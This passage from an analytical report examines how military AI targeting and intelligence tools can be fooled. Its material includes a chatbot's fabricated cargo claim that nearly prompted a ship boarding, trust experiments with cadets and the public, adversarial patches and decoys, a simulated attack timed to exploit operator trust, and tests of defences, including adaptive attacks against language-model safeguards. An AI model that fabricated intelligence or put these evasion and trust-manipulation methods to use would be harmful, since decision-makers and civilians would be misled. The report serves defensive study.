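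CNN could not find out what the cargo was, and the retellings differ on how the chatbot erred. Most say that it misidentified the material, but The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the chatbot made up its conclusion. If the chatbot misread a real entry, such as a pump or a type of steel with several uses, an adversary who controls a manifest could try to cause the same error by choosing the wording. It would be much harder for an adversary to control an error that the chatbot invented.

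The analyst did not catch the mistake and had AI write it up as a standard intelligence report. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account from Știrile ProTV, describes this as the kind of document that military officials trust. The format added no evidence, but it made the central claim look like the result of ordinary intelligence work. Later readers had no obvious way to tell that the claim had come from a chatbot.

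According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report again, discovered the chatbot's role in it and called the operation off.

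The reason they looked again is not public. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. Perhaps they reviewed it because boarding a Chinese ship is so serious. If so, they might have missed the same error about an Iranian truck that was one of hundreds of targets that day.

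The claim was unlikely from the start, because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. The real rates are unknown, but suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries them, and that a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Only about one in 11 flagged ships would be carrying the parts.

The timing probably made the claim easier to believe. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep nuclear weapons out of Iran's hands, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, so its forces were already worried about shipments of nuclear components. Deception planners have long held that it is easier to strengthen an existing belief than to create a new one, a rule known as Magruder's principle. A false report of such a shipment would therefore have suited an adversary that wanted the United States to board a Chinese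 ship.

All the detail comes from one CNN report and its anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The remark that the intelligence report "almost started a war" came from a single source, and other outlets soon exaggerated the story. TechRadar wrote of nuclear arms on board, but CNN's sources had described components. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, attributed the remark to plural "sources" and quoted a Fudan University professor on the danger of putting speed before verification.

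The case is still the most direct public evidence from either war that armed forces began to act on a false report from an AI system. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common rules for verifying the tools' output. Another source said the military has no real guidance on how human oversight of AI targeting would protect civilians and friendly troops.

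Several sources also blamed the way people use the tools, saying that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster and that younger analysts in particular trusted it without enough scrutiny. These are the impressions of a few officials, some of them from an older generation, and they don't show how younger and older analysts would compare if both judged the same false report.

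## Experiments on the people who act on AI output

Psychologists can measure how readily people trust AI by giving them a task and advice that is sometimes wrong, then counting how many follow it. The results matter because, when a person makes the final decision, an error caused by an adversary does harm only through what that person does or fails to do. Specialists in adversarial attacks have mostly ignored that person's role. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, went through a list of 9,275 papers on such attacks and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the model.

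### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People with this bias may act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the system is known to be more reliable. Alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to respond more slowly or stop responding after many false alarms.

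| Adversary's method | Human tendency it exploits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing decoy or planted report | Automation bias (commission) | The operator acts on a false positive |
| Camouflage that hides a target from the model | Automation bias (omission) | Nobody looks for the target |
| A large number of decoys | Alarm fatigue | The operator ignores real alarms too |
| Tricks that make the system look foolish | Algorithm aversion | The operator overrules correct outputs |

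The last method may require only crude decoys. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, describe an earlier experiment in which an aid made mistakes on easily visible targets. People trusted and relied on it less, even though it performed perfectly on the difficult ones. Crude decoys do little harm to an operator who checks the highest scores first, but they might still discredit the detector.

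The usual military example of aversion is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same case to argue that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. If the software presented the right answer badly, the crew may have failed to take it in rather than distrusted it.

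### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then showed them advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

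The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, predicted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

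Cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the reliability of the advice. They suggest that military training helps but do not claim to have proved it.

Skill could explain part of the gap. The public's practice score was hardly better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have little reason to resist advice about it. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. They could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

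The last row of the table, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, is probably misleading. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of those rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

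The switching rates can be roughly corrected for how often each group started with a wrong answer. If the AI's advice was right in half of the rounds, cadets switched to a correct answer in 29 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. Their accuracy in practice suggests that they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those rounds, so they accepted the AI's correction about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives about a fifth. Cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, although the accuracy of first answers may have differed from practice because of time pressure.

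Cadets also responded to what the researchers told them about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in peacetime, but an adversary could exploit that trust, because an evasion attack does not change a detector's test record. A well-calibrated officer may therefore keep trusting a system that the enemy has just learned to fool.

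The experiment tested only errors of commission. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them, so the experiment did not measure whether cadets would search for one that the AI had failed to report.

### Advice that people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often followed AI advice in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing with them at random half the time. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

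The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, 135 people in a laboratory changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67 per cent of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

These percentages cover all disagreements, including those in which the robot was right, so they are not directly comparable with the West Point figures. The cadets could also look at the aircraft again, whereas the drone participants had only their memory of a brief image. They could think for as long as they liked, but without new evidence. Holbrook and colleagues tested civilians and did not try to imitate real targeting procedures.

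Participants who had first seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies. This suggests that an adversary may find it easier to persuade an analyst to dismiss a real target than to accept a false one. However, a reluctance to kill shown in a simulation may not last through months of war.

People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions by military personnel, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none described following it blindly. But following a robot's moral advice is different from accepting its identification of a vehicle, and few people would describe their own behaviour as blind obedience.

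A bad AI system may keep influencing its users for a time after it is removed. In experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after the researchers took it away. A military that discovers a poisoned model may therefore also have to retrain the analysts who used it.

### The NATO deepfake exercise

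In a NATO experiment in late 2025, experienced war planners reportedly ordered military action because of a fabricated news video, despite detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. The account comes from *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, a post by Rauschenbach, an employee of Reality Defender, which made the video. The company sells software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, and the post recommends such software at every level of command.

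The post does not say how many planners took part, how many believed the video, or what planners who had not seen it decided. It attributes the planners' decisions to time pressure as well as the video, but includes no comparison with planners who had more time. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies entirely on the company's post, so it is not an independent source.

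The result is plausible, since the planners could be as suggestible as other people, but it is weak evidence about AI decision systems. The video appealed directly to the planners, and they also received output from hostile AI analysis tools. The post does not separate these two effects.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's software used programmed rules rather than machine learning, but its crews, like people who review AI output today, had to decide whether to trust the system's output.

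On 22 March, a battery's display classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment was faulty and did not reply, and the crew fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

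The crew had little other information. They could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence found that instructors had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. A US investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

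Commanders then added a human check by putting launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made them ready. In April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

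The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three posts were looking at the same false track, their agreement counted as only one piece of evidence.

The low base rate of enemy missiles also made the crews' task harder. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. Those two errors were a tiny fraction of the flights but 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements.

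Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had investigated the incidents for the Army. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) names automation bias but puts most of the blame on designers, trainers and commanders. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews' training never included this information, so they could hardly guard against the fault. *Machine Failing* also attributes the shootdowns partly to poor acquisition and software development.

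Nobody has suggested that Iraq caused either error, but the aftermath shows what an adversary could gain from a few false positives. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so Hawley concludes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately for the coalition, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

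### How people respond to repeated false alarms

Designers of safety systems usually set detection thresholds low because they fear a missed event more than a false alarm, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. In a simulated drone task that Smith and colleagues cite, people complied less with alerts when the false alarm rate was high.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 hospital care providers who used standard alarm settings with 15 whose settings had been adjusted to the patient. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to more of them. Across all 30 providers, the correlation between perceived alarm workload and response was −0.54, so perceived workload accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in response.

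Driving studies are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that participants ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false alarm rate. An adversary therefore can't assume that a given number of decoys will make analysts start ignoring alerts.

Smith and colleagues had 36 active-duty US military personnel, all trained to find threats on the seabed, search sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software marked possible targets, but it missed some and raised false alarms. Accuracy with the software held steady as the participants grew tired, but they trusted it less, and their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate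 a possible threat.

The researchers kept the software's error rates secret and did not vary them between sessions. The study therefore shows that tired specialists can cope with constant error rates, but it does not show how they would cope if an adversary suddenly doubled those rates.

### A simulated attack on trust

An adversary could also plan when to cause errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan simulated a person who completes ten tasks with an AI system and adjusts their trust after each one:

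new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × rating of the latest result

The person accepts the AI's answers while their trust in it is at least 0.7 and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Suppose trust starts at 0.8. A bad result rated 0.1 lowers it to 0.66, and the person stops relying on the AI. A good result rated 0.9 then raises it to 0.71, and the AI can mislead the person again.

In the simulation, an adversary with ten chances to attack did the most damage by attacking twice, because further attacks destroyed the trust the adversary needed. The best plan was to attack the first and last tasks and let the person's trust in the AI recover in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the person trusted the AI by default, and less often when the person's own judgement was more accurate.

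No people took part, and some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, a simulated person who accepts more AI answers will accept more false ones. Fan and colleagues also assume that the adversary knows exactly how trust changes and can never fool the person's own judgement. In practice, a good dummy launcher may fool both the detector and the analyst.

The model also assumes that the person soon notices a bad result. That is reasonable for a decoy that a patrol inspects, so an adversary might benefit from spacing out its false positives. But an operator may never learn about a launcher that the system missed. The operator's trust would then stay high even if the adversary hid launchers every day.

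### When human review stops helping

Human review can catch many induced false positives if the reviewer has both independent evidence and time to use it. The cadets, who had a picture and a guide, rejected most wrong advice in rounds limited to 7 or 10 seconds. The Patriot crew had a full minute but little evidence beyond the incorrect display, and they fired. More time would have helped them mainly because the Tornado's changing course would have given them new evidence.

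Showing reviewers more of the AI's output does not necessarily help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that a more transparent aid led people in a visual search experiment to raise more false alarms when the aid was 33 or 66 per cent accurate, but not when it was 83 per cent accurate. If an attack lowers a detector's accuracy, a display that was harmless in testing could start to mislead its users.

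None of these studies identifies how many alarms per hour make review stop working, and the limit depends on how long each check takes. When alarms arrive faster than reviewers can check them, reviewers must skip some or approve them without a proper look. Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship when they had one unusual case to examine. Close review can also be dangerous. Hawley warns that operators who insist on controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack, the situation in which Patriot's automatic mode is most useful.

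Checking alarms does not catch false negatives, as in RAND's vignette. Even analysts who search the whole image can miss targets. Smith and colleagues describe an effect called satisfaction of search, in which people stop looking once they have found one target. An adversary could exploit this by parking a convincing decoy near a camouflaged launcher. The detector would mark the decoy, and the analyst might approve it and move on to the next image.

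## Tests of defences built into the model

Human review does not catch targets that the detector never reports, so engineers have tried to make the models harder to fool. Many of their defences did well in early tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model learns from pictures that its own engineers have attacked. For each training picture, software finds the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture:

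min_θ E [ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

The symbols are the same as in the fast gradient sign method, and δ is the change to the picture. The inner maximum is the attack, which may change each pixel by up to ε. E is the average over all training pictures, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, training takes about eleven times as much computation, because the software computes ten gradients to attack each picture, then one more to adjust the weights.

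Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. They test each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. The table compares ordinary models with the best defended ones in the May 2026 version of the ranking. ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs, larger and more varied than CIFAR-10.

| Pictures and limit on changes | Model | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack |
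|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Best defended, same design | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 steps | Best defended, any design | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps | Best defended, same design | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps | Best defended, any design | 78.6% | 59.7% |

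The fairest comparison is between models of the same design, where the defence lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 on ImageNet. The best defended ImageNet model is more accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary one, but it is a larger, newer network and would presumably be more accurate still without the defence. Even the best defended models get a quarter to two fifths of the attacked pictures wrong.

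A small loss of accuracy can matter a great deal when targets are rare. In the example with 100,000 satellite tiles, a defence that raised the false positive rate from 0.001 to 0.0024 would add about 140 false alarms, the same number that the adversary's 200 decoys caused.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in bad weather. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary model classified 74 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 22 to 39 per cent correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of blur, noise and weather, but an operator in a foggy region might miss more launchers because of the defence than because of the adversary.

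### Radar classifiers trained on attacks

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Three networks correctly identified 92 to 98 per cent of clean images, and 75 to 84 per cent when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. Zhang and colleagues cite ordinary networks that exceed 99 per cent on clean MSTAR images, so the defence may lower accuracy on clean images by one to seven percentage points. On a harder collection of ship images, with only 500 for training, the same networks scored 45 to 55 per cent on clean images and 39 to 42 per cent under attack.

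Robust networks tend to be large, which is a problem on a small satellite. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank one of their networks to an eighteenth of its size, and its accuracy under attack fell by only 2.3 points.

The scores under attack are probably a little too high, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues used only one attack method, a longer version of the one used in training. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a defended model had 58 per cent accuracy under a similar attack and 52 per cent under part of AutoAttack. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack has lowered almost all the robustness figures that inventors of defences originally published.

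More importantly, an adversary might not attack this way. The test altered every pixel slightly, which requires access to the operator's data, whereas a metal reflector changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one kind of attack to another, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that the protection of road-sign detectors varied with the attacks used in training. To protect against reflectors, an operator would have to include them in the training, as RAND did when it retrained its radar detector.

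### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the best-known method. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change smaller than

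R = σ · z(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a noisy copy, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, as in the formula for d′. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

Altering an image by an amount r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof considers the worst case, in which the model's boundary between two answers is perpendicular to the shift. The position on the bell curve then falls from z(p) to z(p) − r/σ. The most common answer keeps its majority as long as that number is above zero, which means r must be less than σ · z(p).

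Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model calls 99 per cent of the noisy copies a launcher. Then z(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. An attacker who changes every pixel of a 128-by-128 radar image by c makes a change of 128c, so the guarantee holds for c up to 0.0045, just over one of the 255 brightness steps. Van Lier and colleagues used 8 steps in their attack on vehicle detectors. A patch that changes 100 pixels by half the brightness range makes a change of 5, far above the guaranteed 0.58.

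Adding more noise widens the guarantee but can also obscure the target. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on MSTAR images in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, along with their own replacement for it. In the replacement, a generative model redraws the vehicle as the radar might have recorded it from other angles, and a majority vote over the classifier's answers for the redrawn images decides the result.

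| Defence | No attack | Every pixel changed by up to 0.005 | Three false radar reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 31% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.002 | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Ten redrawn views | 95% | 94% | 86% |

Smoothing failed at both noise levels. At σ = 0.002, the guarantee covers only changes less than a hundredth the size of the pixel attack in the table. At σ = 0.02, the classifier did little better than guessing among ten vehicles. The comparison may be unfair to smoothing, because the method normally requires a classifier trained on noisy images, and Brignac and colleagues seem not to have used one. The rise in accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent without an attack is also odd, since such faint noise should hardly matter. The two figures may come from different sets of images.

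The redrawn views did very well, but the attacker in this test targeted only the classifier and did not account for the generative model in front of it. Brignac and colleagues leave an attack on the whole system for future work. Their method also has no proof of robustness, so 94 per cent is best read as the score against an adversary who does not know about the defence.

Smoothing is also slow. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), whose paper on aerial car detectors is also called *ARMOR*, consider it impractical for object detection because it requires running the model thousands of times for every video frame.

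### Certifying against a patch

An adversary can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount, so a certificate against patches has to limit the patch's area instead of the amount of change. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs a detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part blacked out. Suppose a lorry is 100 pixels long in the image and a patch covers pixels 40 to 60, counting from the front. A copy with everything beyond pixel 35 blacked out hides the patch but still shows the front of the lorry. If the detector recognises the lorry from its front, the system reports it, whatever pattern the patch carries. The operator certifies the lorry by checking that, for every position the patch could take, the detector recognises the lorry in at least one copy that hides the patch.

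This reasoning assumes a small patch, and usually only one. *ObjectSeeker*, for example, considers a square patch that lies on the object and takes up 2 per cent of the image. An army that wraps a whole vehicle in a computed pattern leaves no clean part for the detector to recognise. The detector must also identify a vehicle from a fragment, which is difficult when the whole vehicle is only 26 pixels wide.

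The guarantee also reduces accuracy and adds computing time. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) benchmarked patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP, for pedestrians. Against one patch, YOLOv3 scored 32 per cent with no defence, 69 per cent with *ObjectSeeker* and 87 per cent with the best uncertified defence. They also found that *ObjectSeeker*'s computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

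### Processing the image first

Blurring or compressing an image before the model analyses it can remove the fine detail an adversary has computed. In the driving study, a blurring filter raised a stop-sign detector's precision, the share of its reports that were right, from 90 to 97 per cent against attacks using the fast gradient sign method. But an adversary can compute a pattern of broad, smooth shapes instead, which also survive printing and distance better. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression helped a car detector against random speckled patches but made almost no difference against a smooth, computed patch.

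Zhang and colleagues suggest resizing each image several times and giving each version to a separate model. They expect that no patch will fool every model, and that disagreement among the models will alert a person. The defence relies on the patch working at only a few sizes, so a large pattern covering the whole vehicle would test it better than the small patches on RAND's Jeep.

Other defences find the patch and erase it. Some learn to do this from examples of patches, while others look for areas unlike anything in ordinary pictures, much as Liezenga and colleagues did to find poisoned training pictures with AutoDetect. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. These are the results for three of the defences against patches meant to hide a person.

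| Defence | Average AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – |
| SAC, trained to outline patches | 61% | 0.04 seconds |
| NutNet, looks for unusual areas | 77% | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD, compares areas with their surroundings | 76% | 32 seconds |

PAD is far too slow for video. SAC is fast but depends heavily on the patches in its training data. The detector's AP was only 4 per cent against one pattern that was new to SAC. AP rose to 71 per cent after the team retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include that pattern. An army could exploit this weakness by keeping its patterns secret until the first day of a war.

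Patches that resemble natural pictures, such as a dog, often got past the defences. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a failure, but those patches did less damage even without a defence. With NutNet in use, AP was 81 per cent against one natural-looking patch and 68 per cent against a strong ordinary one, so the adversary would still have done better with the more conspicuous ordinary patch.

Erasing suspicious areas can cause the error it is meant to prevent. In tests with printed patches photographed by phone from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them, which led the detector to give wrong answers. Such a defence might also misidentify a vehicle in unusual camouflage as a patch.

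### RAND's reserve models and shuffled pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on the small CIFAR-10 classifier they had used to measure the value of secrecy. The first was meant to limit the damage if a spy steals the model. The operator splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. After a theft, the operator switches to a reserve model, and the adversary's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box one.

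Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 per cent under a black-box attack, while one model trained on all the data scored 18 per cent. None of these models would be useful in practice, but the comparison shows the trade-off in splitting the data. A stolen model trained on all the data scores 8 per cent. If the smaller models typically score 11 per cent, splitting the data gains the operator 3 points after a theft but loses 7 points before it. Splitting would therefore be worthwhile only if the operator expected to face an adversary with a stolen model more than 70 per cent of the time. The operator must also notice the theft in order to switch models.

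An operator could more simply train every reserve model on all the data instead of splitting the data among them, and this might work as well, or nearly as well, after a theft. In RAND's earlier test, an attacker with the same training data and design, but a separately trained model, reduced accuracy to 10 per cent.

The second defence shuffled each picture's pixels in a secret order before classifying it. Attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 per cent, because this kind of network recognises objects from patterns of neighbouring pixels. The shuffling can work only while the order stays secret, although Zhang and colleagues write that it works however much the adversary knows about the model. An adversary who recovers the order from a captured drone can shuffle its own pictures in the same way and compute the attack as before.

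### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Some defences seem strong only because they prevent the attacker's software from computing a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.54 and 0.541 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the model's score. The gradient is zero, and a standard attack cannot use it to choose how to change the pixels. But a pixel raised to 0.56 rounds to 0.6, and enough such changes can still fool the model. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it when checking the result.

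In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on obscured gradients of this kind. They got round those seven with attacks tailored to each. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods of detecting manipulated input, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences in 2020. Detectors of manipulated input fail for a similar reason. Each measures some statistic, such as how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and the attacker can keep that statistic within the normal range by adding it to the loss. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) concludes from this history that testers must let the attacker know the defence and adapt to it.

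Recent evaluations have found the same problem. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences tested, although the defences' developers had reported rates near zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports an attack that got past leading defences that disguise a model's scores from anyone who probes it. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines image classifiers with extra dummy answers that absorb attacks harmlessly. Standard test software greatly overestimates how robust these classifiers are because it aims for the easiest wrong answer and stops when it reaches a dummy.

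Zheng and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which bypassed SAC easily, while PAD held up fairly well. They explain that PAD relies on a large, complex model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. Given the 2018 finding, that is a reason for suspicion as much as for confidence, because a more patient attacker may get round the difficulty.

A defence that fails against adaptive attacks can still stop patterns prepared for an undefended model, and a military adversary may never learn which defence the operator uses. But the operator cannot know whether the adversary has found out, so it has no good reason to rely on a score from a test in which the attacker did not know about the defence.

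### A defence for small collections of aerial pictures

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and an army may have only a few hundred labelled pictures from a new drone or region. Wang and colleagues, who had 780 training pictures of cars on a side street, tried adversarial training but left it out of their results because it was unstable and performed badly.

Their own method uses the boxes people already drew around the cars. It blacks out everything outside the boxes during part of the training, so that the detector learns from the cars and not the street. It also puts patches of random pixels on the cars. They then measured the detector's average score for real cars, where 0.50 is the usual detection threshold.

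| Patch on the car roof | Ordinary fine-tuned detector | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Computed against another detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Computed against this detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, computed against another detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |

These are among the more convincing results for a defence because they include an adaptive attack and printed patches. Smoothing, compression and PAD scored at most 0.30 against a patch computed for the fine-tuned detector they protected, even though the patch was not designed to beat those defences.

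But when Wang and colleagues varied their adaptive attack, the strongest version reduced the average score to 0.48, just below the threshold, so the system would fail to report many cars. The tests with printed patches also did not use adaptive attacks. The method did poorly with motion blur, which is a serious drawback on a moving drone. Blurred cars without a patch scored 0.65 with the method and 0.95 with the ordinary detector.

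### False alarms, dummies and military images

Most of this work is about false negatives. *ObjectSeeker* and the earlier certified defence *DetectorGuard* (2021) guarantee only that a patch cannot hide an object. This guarantee may make false alarms easier to cause, because a system that reports an object found in any one of many blacked-out copies of an image has many chances to report a false one. Zheng and colleagues tested patches that create false objects, but put those results in a supplement and based their main ranking on patches that hide people.

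Training a detector to avoid misses can also cause false alarms, even without an adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained their detector only on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds, it marked parts of real backgrounds as cars, and its AP on clean pictures fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Adding the original pictures back for a final round of training fixed this.

In principle, adversarial training can protect against both false negatives and false positives, since any wrong answer raises the loss. For a detector, the training would have to include attacks that create false objects on empty ground as well as attacks that hide vehicles. The two MSTAR studies can't show whether this works, because their classifiers only distinguish between types of vehicle, not between vehicles and empty ground.

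The MSTAR tests are still the most direct evidence on military targets, but all their attacks were digital. Van Lier and colleagues attacked an undefended detector, but offered their results as a basis for designing resistant detectors. Wang and colleagues used civilian cars, and Zheng and colleagues used pedestrians, mostly photographed from the ground.

Plywood launchers and inflatable tanks fool a detector by having the shape and colours it has correctly learned to recognise, and they carry no computed pattern for a defence to remove. Retraining the detector on dummies that have already been identified may help, but the adversary can then build them differently.

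## Tests of defences around the model

Training cannot teach a model that relies on camera images to reject a plywood launcher that looks exactly like a real one, but radar may distinguish the two. An operator who expects the adversary to occasionally fool the model can add other sensors, control where data come from, keep the model secret and replace it quickly when it fails.

### Why a pattern that fools a camera need not fool radar

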